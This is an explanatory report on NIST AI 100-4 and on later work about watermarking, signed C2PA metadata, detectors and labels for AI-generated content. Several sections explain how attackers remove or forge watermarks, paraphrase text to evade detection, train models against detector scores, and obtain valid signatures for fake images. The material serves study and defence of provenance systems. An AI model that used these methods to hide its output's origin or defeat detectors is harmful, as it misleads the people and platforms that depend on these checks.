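# NIST AI 100-4: The US Government's 2024 Report on Synthetic Content and the Limits of Watermarking

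## What the report is and why it was written

*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4) surveys the technical methods for showing where digital content came from and whether AI was used to make it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency that works on measurement and technical standards, published the report on 20 November 2024 through its US AI Safety Institute (AISI). The department had set up AISI inside NIST a year earlier to study the risks of advanced AI and write guidance on testing it. In June 2025, the department renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

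NIST AI 100-4 describes how each method works, reviews its known failures, and lists open research problems. It does not endorse any product or set a minimum performance standard for watermarks or detectors. NIST does not regulate AI companies, and the report is not binding.

The report responds to different kinds of harm. Some harms fall on particular people, as when someone makes fake sexual images of real adults or children, or a scammer uses a cloned voice to talk someone into a payment. Disinformation does less harm to each person but affects the whole public. The difference matters because knowing that a picture is fake helps a voter more than it helps the person in the picture. NIST acknowledges that victims of fake intimate images suffer humiliation whether or not the images are labeled.

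### Basic terms

Executive Order 14110, President Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI, defines *synthetic content* as images, video, audio or text that algorithms, including AI, have generated or significantly altered. Taken literally, this covers the output of much ordinary software, so NIST concentrates on content that AI has made or changed in ways that affect how people understand it.

*Provenance* is the origin of a piece of content and the history of changes to it. *Digital content transparency* is NIST's name for documenting that history and giving people access to it. *Content authentication* is the narrower task of using provenance records to establish that an item is authentic, meaning not synthetic. Authentic content can still mislead. A genuine photograph of one riot, posted as a photograph of another, passes every technical check, and NIST warns that passing can make the false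 claim more believable.

### The map of methods

People can record the provenance of content when they make or edit it, a practice NIST calls provenance data tracking. One way to do this is with a watermark, which puts the information into the content's pixels, sound samples or words. People can see or hear an overt watermark, such as the logo across a stock photograph. A covert watermark is a signal so slight that only software can find it. Engineers call a watermark robust if it survives ordinary handling such as compression, cropping or light editing. They call it secure if it withstands deliberate removal and spoofing, which means forging a watermark so that content seems to come from a source that did not make it.

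The other way is metadata, information that accompanies the content, usually inside the same file, such as the time, the device and any edits. Anyone with a copy of the file can change or delete its metadata. Signed metadata adds a digital signature, which shows who vouched for the information and whether anyone has altered it since. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry-led group, publishes an open specification for signing metadata. Watermarks and metadata both work for real content as well as synthetic content. For example, a camera maker can sign a photograph.

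Detection tries to determine whether a finished item is synthetic. Software can look for a watermark or metadata record that somebody left on purpose. It can also look for accidental traces of generation, such as shadows that do not match the light or a balance of fine and coarse detail unlike that of a real photograph. NIST calls this second method automated content-based detection. People can also judge the item themselves with help from software, or check the software's decision. A detector that flags a human-made item as synthetic produces a false positive, and one that passes a synthetic item produces a false negative.

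People can't see or hear a covert watermark, so they learn about it only if a platform reads it and displays a label. NIST therefore distinguishes indirect disclosure, which machines read, from direct disclosure, which people see or hear.

The branches overlap, since a covert watermark is useless without a detector that can read it. NIST also suggests using some methods together. A covert watermark is more likely than signed metadata to stay with an image as it moves between platforms, but the metadata provides more information if it is still attached. NIST thinks provenance records may help the general public, while content-based detectors may be better left to analysts at platforms and specialist organisations. It recommends layering several methods for election security or criminal investigations.

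AI services could store everything they generate and check suspect items against that record, but NIST found too little research on the idea and left it for future work. Education, regulation and market incentives appear on the report's diagram but are mostly outside the scope of its text. NIST acknowledges, however, that technical methods affect society only through the people and organisations that use them.

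That concession underlies the report's main finding: "None of these techniques offer comprehensive solutions on their own." NIST repeats this almost word for word in the conclusion. Detectors make mistakes, and the other techniques depend on people: developers must be willing to add watermarks, platforms must be willing to keep metadata, and readers must understand labels.

### What the executive order required

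Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the text he sent to Congress, sets out four tasks in sequence in section 4.5. The first three have deadlines, and the second and third deadlines are counted from the completion of the previous task. The dates below are therefore the latest possible if every office met its deadline.

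| Part of section 4.5 | Who had to act | Task | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Secretary of Commerce | Report to the White House budget office (OMB) and the national security adviser on existing and possible methods | 240 days from the order | 26 June 2024 |
| (b) | Secretary of Commerce, with OMB | Write guidance on existing tools for authenticating content and detecting synthetic content | 180 days from the report | 23 December 2024 |
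| (c) | OMB, in consultation with other departments | Tell federal agencies how to label and authenticate the content they produce or publish | 180 days from the guidance | 21 June 2025 |
| (d) | Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council | Consider changing federal purchasing rules to reflect the guidance | None | None |

Biden listed six subjects for the first report: authenticating content and tracking its provenance; labelling synthetic content; detecting it; preventing generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent; testing the software for all of these; and auditing and maintaining synthetic content. NIST reproduces the list in its summary. The fourth subject is why a report otherwise about provenance has a long chapter on filtering training data, prompts and outputs to stop abusive images.

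The chain of steps required nothing directly of the private sector. It applied to the government's own content and was meant to let people confirm that an official video or notice was authentic. Only the last step could have bound companies, since firms that sell to the government follow its purchasing rules, but the council was required only to consider changing those rules. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the third deadline.

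NIST AI 100-4 is separate from the report that section 4.5(a) required. In *Synthetic Content* (2023), a web page about the assignment, NIST explained that it was "contributing to" a report by the Secretary of Commerce and that its own draft would "inform" that report. The Secretary's report was for two named readers in the White House, while NIST's document was for the public. The deadline for the guidance in part (b) was counted from the day the Secretary submitted the other report, not from the day NIST published its own.

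### From request for information to final text

In December 2023, NIST asked the public for information about its assignments under the order. It combined the answers with the work of its Generative AI Public Working Group to write a first draft of *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), which it released for comment on 29 April 2024 along with three other AI drafts. The comment period closed on 2 June.

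NIST lists 48 submissions on this draft. Many came from organisations with a product or a specification at stake: Adobe, the watermarking firms Digimarc and Verance, the provenance company Truepic, the voice-security company Pindrop, and C2PA itself. Three music trade associations filed jointly. Thorn, which works against child sexual abuse, and several digital-rights groups also commented. NIST says the final report reflects public feedback but does not attribute specific changes to commenters, so any link between a comment and a change is an inference.

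The Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit that works on civil liberties online, agreed with the draft that no technique was comprehensive. In its *Comment on NIST AI 100-4* (2024), the group argued that no single platform or AI company could make labelling work alone. Its main request was that NIST recommend a standing process for developers, platforms, researchers, civil society and users to coordinate. It also counted at least eight calls for more research in the draft and pointed out that NIST had not said who should give independent researchers the data they would need. In the body of the final text, NIST still writes that success depends on coordination and still lists research topics, but it proposes no forum for coordination and no arrangement for giving researchers access to data.

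The same group had more success with its detailed requests. It had asked NIST to discuss existing shared databases of digital fingerprints for known abusive images, including StopNCII, and to consider warning messages for users whose prompts trigger a filter. Both are in the final version. The group had also wanted NIST to treat child abuse material and non-consensual images of adults separately, because software cannot determine consent from a picture. NIST kept the two in one chapter but added a caution that methods may not work equally well for both.

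Several privacy groups commented on the draft, including the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data protection, on 29 May, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the World Privacy Forum on 2 June. The draft discussed privacy mostly in connection with metadata. The final version adds a subsection on watermarks, in which NIST points out that a covert watermark carrying data about a tool's user could expose that person without their knowledge. Such a watermark is harder to notice than a logo and harder to remove than metadata, according to NIST.

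The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, media organisations and civil society groups, also commented on 2 June. The final text draws on case studies of labelling that the Partnership had collected. In one, the BBC used AI face-swapping to protect interviewees' anonymity and told viewers so in captions and narration. NIST cautions that the organisations in these studies were describing their own practice.

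### How the final version differs

NIST put two cautions in the summary that were not in the April version, where hurried readers will see them. It now states that the efficacy of many of the methods is "not fully examined yet" and that most may be years away from wide deployment on mobile devices. The second caution is more striking because so much of the world's photography and viewing happens on phones.

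The final version omits several parts of the draft. One is a table of current adoption, which showed provenance tracking in use mainly for images and video, by well-resourced software and media companies and some hardware makers, and detection spread across industry with a focus on deepfakes. Without an equivalent table, readers learn much less about who was using the methods than about how they work. NIST also removed intellectual property and copyright from its list of harms and "asserting ownership of content" from the purposes of transparency, which narrows the subject to where content came from and leaves out who owns it. Finally, NIST cut a passage from the chapter on harms about the heavier burden that synthetic content can place on people who already face discrimination.

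The final version is also better organized. The draft listed several ways of guessing whether a text is AI-written, such as measuring how predictable its words are, under provenance tracking. These methods record nothing about a text's origin, and the final version lists them under detection. It also gives labels their own section, whereas the draft covered them in a short list at the start of a chapter, with remarks on public trust scattered elsewhere.

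NIST revised its discussion of watermarks most thoroughly. It added accurate detection to the properties of a good watermark and broadened the meaning of security to cover forgery as well as removal. It also became more critical of existing watermarks. In April, NIST wrote that researchers had shown that "many" covert watermarks were vulnerable to tampering. By November, it had concluded that "most current watermarking schemes" were vulnerable to removal.

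## How watermarks work and why the report found them unreliable

Every covert watermark needs a rule for making small changes to the content and a detector that can recognise those changes later. The simplest rules overwrite parts of the finished content. For example, software can replace the last binary digit of chosen pixels in an image, which changes their colour too slightly for anyone to see. NIST notes that compression or cropping can destroy such marks. Newer methods spread the mark throughout the content while the model is generating it.

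### A pattern in an image's starting noise

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and refine it step by step into a picture that matches the prompt. The starting noise influences the whole picture, so a developer can hide a signal in it. NIST's example is the tree ring watermark, which puts a ring-shaped pattern into the noise's frequencies, meaning its balance of coarse and fine variation. The model then turns this noise into a normal-looking picture. To check a picture for the watermark, the developer runs the refinement backwards to estimate the starting noise and looks for the ring pattern in that estimate.

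Ordinary edits tend to weaken a mark like this without erasing it. The tradeoff is that only someone with access to the model can detect it, and sometimes they also need a secret key. The mark can also carry little information beyond its own presence.

### Red and green tokens in text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. In the red/green scheme, software uses a secret key and the text just before that point to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount before the draw. The lists change with the preceding text, so the scheme does not favour any one word throughout. The text reads normally but contains more green tokens than chance would produce.

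The detector does not need the language model. With the key, it can rebuild the lists for each position, count the green tokens and calculate a score:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the passage, g is the number of green ones, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Text written without the key would contain about γT green tokens by chance. The square root is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation around γT. So z is the number of standard deviations by which g exceeds γT. If the operator sets the threshold at 4, unmarked text should cross it about three times in 100,000, provided the tokens behave like independent coin tosses.

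The numbers in this table are illustrative. They assume that half the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.5) and that the threshold is 4.

| Passage | Green tokens | Expected by luck | z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 140 | 100 | 5.7 | Detected |
| 50 tokens, unedited | 35 | 25 | 2.8 | Missed |
| 200 tokens, after rewriting | 110 | 100 | 1.4 | Missed |

Both unedited passages are 70% green, but 50 tokens are too few to rule out chance. At that rate, a passage needs 100 tokens to reach the threshold. Rewriting replaces watermarked tokens with words chosen without the key, so the green share falls back towards half. The operator could catch the short passage by lowering the threshold to 2, but would then also flag about 2% of human-written passages.

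Some text is hard for the scheme to watermark because it allows almost no choice of words. NIST gives the example of "1 + 1 =", which has only one sensible continuation, so the answer looks the same with or without a watermark. Code and short factual answers have the same problem.

Raising the scores of green tokens also changes what the model writes. Other schemes leave the probabilities unchanged and use the key to supply the randomness for choosing each token. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, can work this way. It draws several candidate tokens, gives each a number computed from the key and the preceding text, and runs a knockout tournament in which the higher number advances. The detector recomputes the numbers and averages them, and marked text has a higher average than unmarked text. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, point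 out that any single answer is as varied as before, but with one fixed key, repeated answers to the same prompt become more alike.

### Capacity, robustness, distortion and access

A watermark can store data such as a timestamp, a model identifier or a link to a fuller record. But a designer can change an image or recording only so much before people notice. Within that limit, the designer can use the changes to store more data, or to repeat the same data so that some copies survive editing. Larger changes allow more of both but cause visible or audible distortion. For images, NIST mentions a partial solution, which is to encode the watermark in a form that a particular edit, such as rotation, does not affect. Most text watermarks avoid this tradeoff because they store no data.

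Another trade-off concerns who can run the detector. NIST calls a watermark public if everything needed to detect it is freely available. Anyone can then build a checking tool, and one website can host detectors for many companies' watermarks. But attackers can use the same tools to check whether they have removed or forged a watermark. Keeping the detector private makes attacks harder, but everyone else must trust the company that holds it and wait for its answer. If each developer has its own private detector, someone with a suspicious paragraph has to try them one by one. NIST lists combining the convenience of public detection with the security of private detection as a problem for future research.

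### What researchers had broken by 2024

NIST judged that most current schemes were vulnerable to removal, based on experiments from 2023 and 2024. For images, researchers had trained AI systems to remove a watermark using only a collection of marked images, without knowing how the scheme worked.

How well a text watermark survives paraphrasing depends on the length of the text. For passages of about 225 words, repeated machine paraphrasing could cut the detection rate to 20%, with some loss of quality. In more realistic conditions, paraphrasing still made short texts much harder to detect but only slightly reduced detection beyond about 400 words. This follows from the formula, in which even a weak surplus of green tokens becomes significant if the text is long enough. However, NIST reports that an attacker who has worked out which words the watermark favours can remove it from longer texts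 too.

Watermarks can also be forged, which is called spoofing. For some text watermarks, researchers used their own unwatermarked model to write passages that detectors attributed to someone else's model 80% of the time. Spoofing of image watermarks reduced detectors' performance by around 5 to 20%, depending on the method. A forged mark may matter little if the only question is whether some AI made a passage, but it matters a great deal to a company whose mark appears on child abuse images that its model did not make. Robustness can even help a forger, because a mark that survives small edits also survives the insertion of a few abusive words, so the altered text still carries the company's watermark.

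NIST had much less evidence on audio and video. Early studies suggested that audio watermarks survived the distortions they had been trained on, performed poorly under others, and did not withstand deliberate attack.

All of this assumes that the content was watermarked in the first place. In most schemes, separate software adds the watermark during or after generation, so anyone who runs the model's code on their own computer can switch that software off without retraining the model. Where developers have trained the model itself to add the watermark, a limited amount of further training may remove that behaviour. This is probably the most serious of NIST's concessions, because better watermark design cannot stop someone from choosing a model that doesn't add a watermark.

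### The impossibility results and the replies

Researchers have proved that an attacker can reliably remove any image watermark that keeps the picture close, pixel by pixel, to an unmarked version, and several studies confirmed this by experiment. The proof does not cover tree ring watermarks, because their pattern shapes the picture from the start and there is no unmarked version to stay close to. NIST therefore thought such methods might be more secure, but experimenters had removed tree ring marks when they had either enough access to the detector or a large set of marked images.

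Several proofs similarly show that an attacker can, in principle, defeat any watermarking scheme for text. The proofs rest on varying assumptions about the attacker's computing power, what counts as successful removal, how far the user can constrain the model's output and, most importantly, whether the attacker can keep changing the text without making it worse. Intuitively, if a request has a great many equally good answers, an attacker who can move freely among them will eventually reach one without the watermark.

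NIST replies that these assumptions may fail in practice. For instance, an attacker without a good unmarked model may only be able to remove the mark by making the text worse. This reply has weakened since 2024 because good paraphrasing is now easy to obtain. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, notes that companies and universities have released several downloadable models that perform comparably to closed ones.

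NIST also replies that, mathematically, a detector's accuracy improves exponentially with the number of independent samples from the same source, even when paraphrasing has almost stripped the mark from each one. In the illustrative example, one rewritten passage with 110 green tokens out of 200 scores only 1.4, but ten such passages together have 1,100 out of 2,000 and score 4.5, which is above the threshold. Combining samples would help a platform investigating an account that posts all day, but not a teacher with a single essay.

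### How the concessions look in 2026

When NIST published its report, text watermarks were mostly a research subject. In July 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) still listed Google as the only one of seven leading AI companies that watermarked text in its products. That changed in August 2026, when an EU duty to mark AI-generated content took effect. Anthropic announced on 10 August that new Claude models would mark their text, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026) reported. OpenAI followed on 5 October with a watermark called textGrain, for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU and for any business customer who switches it on. OpenAI's announcement, *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, called text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations".

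OpenAI's own tests also found that rewriting weakens watermark detection. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens. OpenAI had set the detector to aim for a false positive rate of 1%. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%. That is far more than a light edit, but far less work than the repeated paraphrasing behind NIST's 20%. The two figures come from different schemes and tests, so they do not show that watermarks have become weaker, but they do suggest that rewriting is still a problem for a leading company two years after the NIST report.

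Even with a 1% false positive rate, most flagged passages can be human-written if few of the passages checked came from AI. Suppose someone checks 1,000 passages of 200 tokens and only ten came from ChatGPT. The detector would flag about eight of those ten and about ten that people wrote. The French company Mistral reported better figures in December 2026. According to its *Keyrings and TextOrca*, Mistral's detector found 91 to 95% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Mistral also uses several hidden sets of keys to keep repeated answers varied. The two companies' figures do not show whose watermark is better, because detection depends heavily on length and subject.

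NIST's warning about predictable text has held up especially well. OpenAI found detection "substantially lower" where the model had less freedom in its choice of words, as in mathematics. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude's watermark, a version of SynthID-Text, has fewer word choices to influence in factual passages and code. If Claude only corrects the grammar of a human text, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detected. Anthropic expects the watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, and it gave no detection rates. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two downloadable models and found that detection on code was near chance.

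NIST had warned that some text watermarks might degrade quality, but there is now little evidence that they make prose worse. Google compared users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers across nearly twenty million live Gemini responses and found no significant difference. Google was testing its own product, but Nemecek and colleagues similarly found that watermarking prose made no more difference than changing the random seed. On code, the watermark lowered one model's correctness by three points and had no measurable effect on the other's. Puccetti also concludes that marking does not significantly lower the quality of text.

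In May 2026, OpenAI began adding Google's SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, alongside signed metadata, saying that metadata can disappear when someone resizes a file or takes a screenshot. But OpenAI also warns users that compression, cropping or noise may degrade a watermark, and that an audio clip may be too short for its watermark to be read. Failing to find a watermark therefore does not show that a file came from somewhere else. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, a companion study for the Commission, Fritz (2026) finds several techniques promising but none complete in every context, which is close to NIST's conclusion.

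Puccetti is more favourable than NIST about watermarking text and calls current techniques effective, robust and reliable, with a few weaknesses. But he also finds that no single method meets all the requirements of EU law, because techniques that survive heavy editing are open to forgery, while those that resist forgery are easy to remove. Combining a watermark with signed metadata does not fully solve this, because someone can discard the metadata and alter the text while leaving the watermark in place. In response to NIST's worry about separate detectors, he suggests that a trusted body could run a single public service that passes each text to every participating company's detector, so that users need not try them one by one. The companies would have to agree to take part.

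Anyone can currently use OpenAI's tool for checking images and audio, but only approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use its text detector. OpenAI says it restricts access because the detector may miss watermarks or give false positives. Anthropic said in August that it would soon offer a detection service. Nemecek and colleagues object that outsiders cannot inspect the settings of either Google's or Anthropic's deployed text watermark, so tests of the open-source version cannot confirm how well the deployed ones work. This seems right, and it limits how confidently anyone can say that deployed watermarks have improved on the schemes NIST reviewed.

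NIST also identified a gap in what is known about how often people try to remove watermarks in practice and how often they succeed, and nobody has filled it yet. There is evidence that people want to remove them. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, more than ten thousand users of the software site GitHub had bookmarked a tool that supposedly removed Claude's watermark, though no one had published evidence that it worked.

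## What the report said about signed metadata, detectors and labels

The main alternative to a watermark is signed metadata. NIST describes several specifications for it and gives the most space to C2PA's.

### One photograph through C2PA

When a photographer takes a picture with a C2PA camera, the camera computes a hash of the image, a short string of characters that would be completely different if even one pixel changed. It puts the hash into a *manifest* with statements about the picture, such as the camera model, the time and whether AI was involved. It then signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera, and saves the signed manifest in the image file. If the photographer later crops the picture in compatible software, that software adds and signs a second manifest that refers to the first, so the file builds up a history.

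A newspaper that receives the file can check it with a program called a validator. The validator recomputes the hash to see whether the image has changed since signing, then confirms the signature with the public key that matches the camera's private one. Anyone can make a pair of keys, so the validator also needs a certificate showing whose they are. In the certificate, a company called a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to, for example, a particular camera maker. The validator accepts the certificate only if the authority is on a trust list. Websites prove their identity with the same kind of certificate, as C2PA (2025) points out in a white paper. The paper dates C2PA's official trust list to January 2024, but NIST still described the list as in progress that November.

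Leica released the first consumer camera with this feature in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Google's Pixel 10 phones followed in 2025. In September 2026 Apple announced that the iPhone 18 Pro would sign photo data at the moment of capture. Gregory (2026), who had been asking camera makers for this for more than a decade, welcomes the step in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* NIST warned that most methods might be years away from wide use on phones. That still holds for older and cheaper models, but signing has reached new flagship phones quickly.

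### What a valid signature leaves open

NIST compares a digital signature to notarization. The signature shows that the signer vouched for the metadata, but the signer may still be wrong or lying. A camera can sign a picture that its own built-in AI has altered. Fritz lists the possibility of false signed metadata first among C2PA's limitations, because the specification does not require anyone to verify the statements in a manifest. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) adds that legitimate companies can sign misleading statements.

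In September 2025, Adam Horshack showed that a fake picture can get a valid signature without a stolen key. He generated a picture of a pug flying a plane, converted it to Nikon's file format and exploited a flaw in the multiple-exposure mode of a Nikon Z6 III. The camera signed the picture, which then passed validation, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Nikon paused its authenticity service and promised to revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

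Revocation only helps if validators check for it, and C2PA makes that check optional. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, tested one of Horshack's forgeries months after Nikon had revoked the certificate. Adobe's validator reported the signature as valid and another approved validator reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

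NIST had asked for this kind of outside testing in 2024, when C2PA's main evaluation was an exercise by its own members in imagining possible harms. Golaszewski and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, found more problems:

- An attacker can replace the trusted timestamp on a signed file without detection.
- The Pixel 10 Pro stores location data in a part of the file that the signature does not cover. The researchers inserted a false location, and a validator displayed it without a warning.
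- Signed files can become unverifiable as certificates expire. An image from an Arizona election office's pilot programme passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed it. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. One of them, Neal Krawetz, has a stake in the question because his firm, Hacker Factor, publishes a rival specification called SEAL. But anyone can repeat the tests, and C2PA adopted some of the group's suggestions in January 2026, though none in the next version, in April.

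NIST also worried that a camera that works offline has to store its private key internally, where a thief might extract it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a study by C2PA co-founder Microsoft, adds that a malicious program on the device may be able to use the key even if nobody can copy it. The owner of an ordinary computer can replace any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest. Phones are safer because their hardware can confirm that the signing software is unmodified. The study concludes that a conventional offline camera cannot provide high-confidence provenance unless its makers build in a protected chip. Since version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, certificates can reflect how secure the signing device is, but C2PA has not settled how validators should explain this to the public.

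### Missing metadata and plain text

All this assumes that the manifest is still in the file. Social media platforms often remove metadata to protect users' privacy or save space. Fritz notes that a C2PA record often exceeds 10 kilobytes and can be larger than the picture. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file still strip it. A photograph without a manifest may therefore be genuine, synthetic or a screenshot. This may improve from January 2027, when, according to Young and colleagues, California's AI Transparency Act will require large platforms to keep such data where technically feasible.

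A company can also store a copy of the manifest elsewhere and let people look it up. NIST describes two ways to find the right copy, using either a hash of the picture or an identifier hidden in the picture as a watermark. An ordinary cryptographic hash fails after the slightest edit, while a perceptual hash stays similar for pictures that look alike but sometimes matches the wrong one. Young and colleagues recommend the watermark and would leave perceptual hashes to investigators who can check each match by hand. However, the watermark lookup fails if someone removes the watermark.

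NIST wrote that metadata generally could not travel with raw text copied from one document to another. C2PA has since devised a way to do this. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) explains that the method encodes each byte of the manifest as one of 256 invisible Unicode characters. These characters survive copying and pasting, according to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a PyPI page for software that adds them. They do not survive retyping, and a one-line script can delete them, so the method is better for publishers who want to vouch for their text than for catching people who hide their use of AI.

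### Privacy

Metadata that survives can expose the person who made the file. NIST warned that people may reveal where and when they took a picture without knowing that their tools recorded this information, which in extreme cases could enable human rights abuses. C2PA recommends that tools ask users first, but nobody can enforce the recommendation. The lookup that Young and colleagues recommend has the same privacy risk as other covert watermarks. A source who deletes the metadata from a video to protect herself may not know that a hidden identifier still leads to a stored copy.

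WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026) summarises a longer report on C2PA and surveillance that the human rights group launched in July. The report sets out seven scenarios in which provenance systems could harm people, through misuse by regulators, capture of the system's architecture or faulty implementation. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes one at length. In it, a documentary filmmaker installs C2PA software because her distributors require it, and enters her name and email address during setup. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports. Months later she films a confrontation between managers and workers and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but her name is still in the file. She could have switched this off only in an advanced settings panel she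 had never opened.

The filmmaker is imaginary, but a bad default setting is enough to cause her problem. There is also a risk that a government could make journalists register their identity before their work can carry verified credentials, which C2PA's specification would already allow. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* reviews existing methods for connecting government identity systems to C2PA. Viewers' privacy is at risk too, because a validator that fetches a record from a company's server can reveal who is checking which picture.

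WITNESS still supports provenance tools and wants legal and institutional safeguards in place before those tools spread. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) explores technical ways for a photographer to prove that she works for a news agency without revealing who she is, even to the agency, so that no government can force the agency to name her. C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy, because the only method it permits asks a server about each certificate. Golaszewski and colleagues point out that validators could instead download the whole list of revoked certificates, which would protect privacy better and still catch forgeries.

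### How detectors work and how often they fail

Content-based detectors can work on the output of models that add no watermark. Some look for flaws that a careful person might notice, such as mismatched earrings or implausible blinking. Others measure signals that people cannot see, such as the faint noise pattern that a camera's sensor leaves in every picture or the patterns that image generators leave. For text, a detector can use a language model to measure how predictable the words are, since AI-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing. Many detectors are neural networks that learn to tell real items from synthetic ones by training on labelled examples.

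A detector trained on one generator may miss the traces of another, and compression or resizing can blur the traces it was trained to find. NIST considered tests on generators outside the training data more realistic, because people checking a suspicious picture rarely know what made it. The table gives the results NIST collected, which are mostly from 2022 to 2024 and now of historical interest. *Accuracy* is the share of items that a detector classifies correctly. *AUC* is the probability that a detector gives a random synthetic item a higher score than a random authentic one, so random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

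| Content | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Images from unfamiliar generators (2023 study) | 61–70% | – |
| Images from unfamiliar generators (2022 study) | 50–62% | 52–91% |
| Video (2023 survey) | 62–99% | 82–98% |
| Audio (as of September 2024) | 50% to well above 90% | – |
| Short texts | Near chance | Near chance |
| Texts of about 750 words | – | About 90% |

The wide ranges for video and audio come from differences in methods and test material, so the top figures are a poor guide to how a detector would perform on a noisy phone call. For the longer texts, the best detectors kept an AUC of about 80% or more even after paraphrasing. But someone who can retrain a language model can use a detector's scores to train the model to evade detection, and NIST reports that this reduced several detectors' performance to chance or below.

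Detectors also wrongly flagged English text as machine-generated more often when the writer was not a native speaker. This is likely because people writing in a second language use more common words and simpler constructions, which detectors based on predictability misclassify as machine-written. NIST notes that universities had already wrongly accused students of cheating because of these tools' results. Most text detectors worked only in English, and most research on synthetic voices covered only English speech.

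People were not reliably better than automated detectors at identifying synthetic content. In a 2023 study, experienced chatbot users correctly classified between 61% and 100% of answers, depending on language and subject. Another study that year found human judgments of text no better than chance, and a 2024 study found similar results for images, audio and video. NIST therefore questioned whether adding a human reviewer would help, and listed the question as a subject for research.

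More recent evidence for images and video is mixed. Young and colleagues think Microsoft's detectors could reach about 95% accuracy on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them, though they call this speculation. By contrast, they cite a 2025 study in which off-the-shelf image detectors had a precision below 70% on difficult test sets, so more than three in ten of the pictures they flagged were real. Pictures that AI has only partly altered are harder to detect, and so is synthetic speech, because voices, accents and recording quality vary so much.

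Deliberate attacks lower these figures. In research that Young and colleagues cite, attacks left some detectors catching fewer than 30% of deepfakes. Microsoft cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 41% to 2% by training its detector on the attackers' images, but expects this to stop only less sophisticated attackers. It advises companies to give detectors only to trusted partners, limit the number of queries and withhold the detector's confidence score, which an attacker could use to refine a fake.

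Better detectors also create a new problem, because the more people trust a detector, the more damage it does when it classifies a fake as real. Even a correct result can mislead people. Someone who wants to discredit a real photograph can have an AI system produce a near-copy, then publish a detector's accurate finding that the copy is synthetic.

### Is 80% detection at a 1% false positive rate enough?

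NIST asks this question and replies that it depends on the use. It also depends on how much of the material is synthetic, as in the earlier example of ChatGPT passages. If *p* is the synthetic share, *t* the share of synthetic items that the detector catches and *f* its false positive rate, then

share of flags that are correct = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The table applies this to 10,000 items, with *t* at 80% and *f* at 1%.

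| Synthetic items | Caught | Missed | Authentic items flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 95 | 81% |
| 123 | 98 | 25 | 99 | 50% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 100 | 7% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but most of its flags in the last row are wrong. A platform might still find the flags useful, since its reviewers would have to check only 108 items instead of 10,000. A university that treated each flag as proof would accuse about 100 innocent students to catch eight.

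For this reason, some researchers report what share of synthetic items a detector catches when its false positive rate is held to a much stricter limit, such as 0.01%. That limit would leave about one false flag in the last row. But a stricter limit usually makes a detector miss more synthetic items, and accuracy and AUC figures do not show how many.

### Labels can lower trust in honest media

Provenance data and detector results reach most people as labels, and NIST found little agreement on how to design them. Too much detail confuses readers, and too little leaves them unable to interpret the label. NIST also cites research that distinguishes labels about how an item was made ("AI-generated") from labels about its likely effect ("deceptive"). Readers may take "AI-generated" to mean "deceptive". Techdirt similarly objects to marking all AI-assisted text, because the mark puts people who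 use AI to write in a second language or to cope with a disability in the same category as people who use it to deceive.

In one study that NIST describes, provenance information reduced people's trust in manipulated media, as intended. But when a label marked the provenance as incomplete or falsified, people trusted even honest content less than if they had seen no provenance information. They did not distinguish the reliability of the provenance information from that of the content. NIST concluded that, if this effect is widespread, showing flawed provenance data could be worse than showing none.

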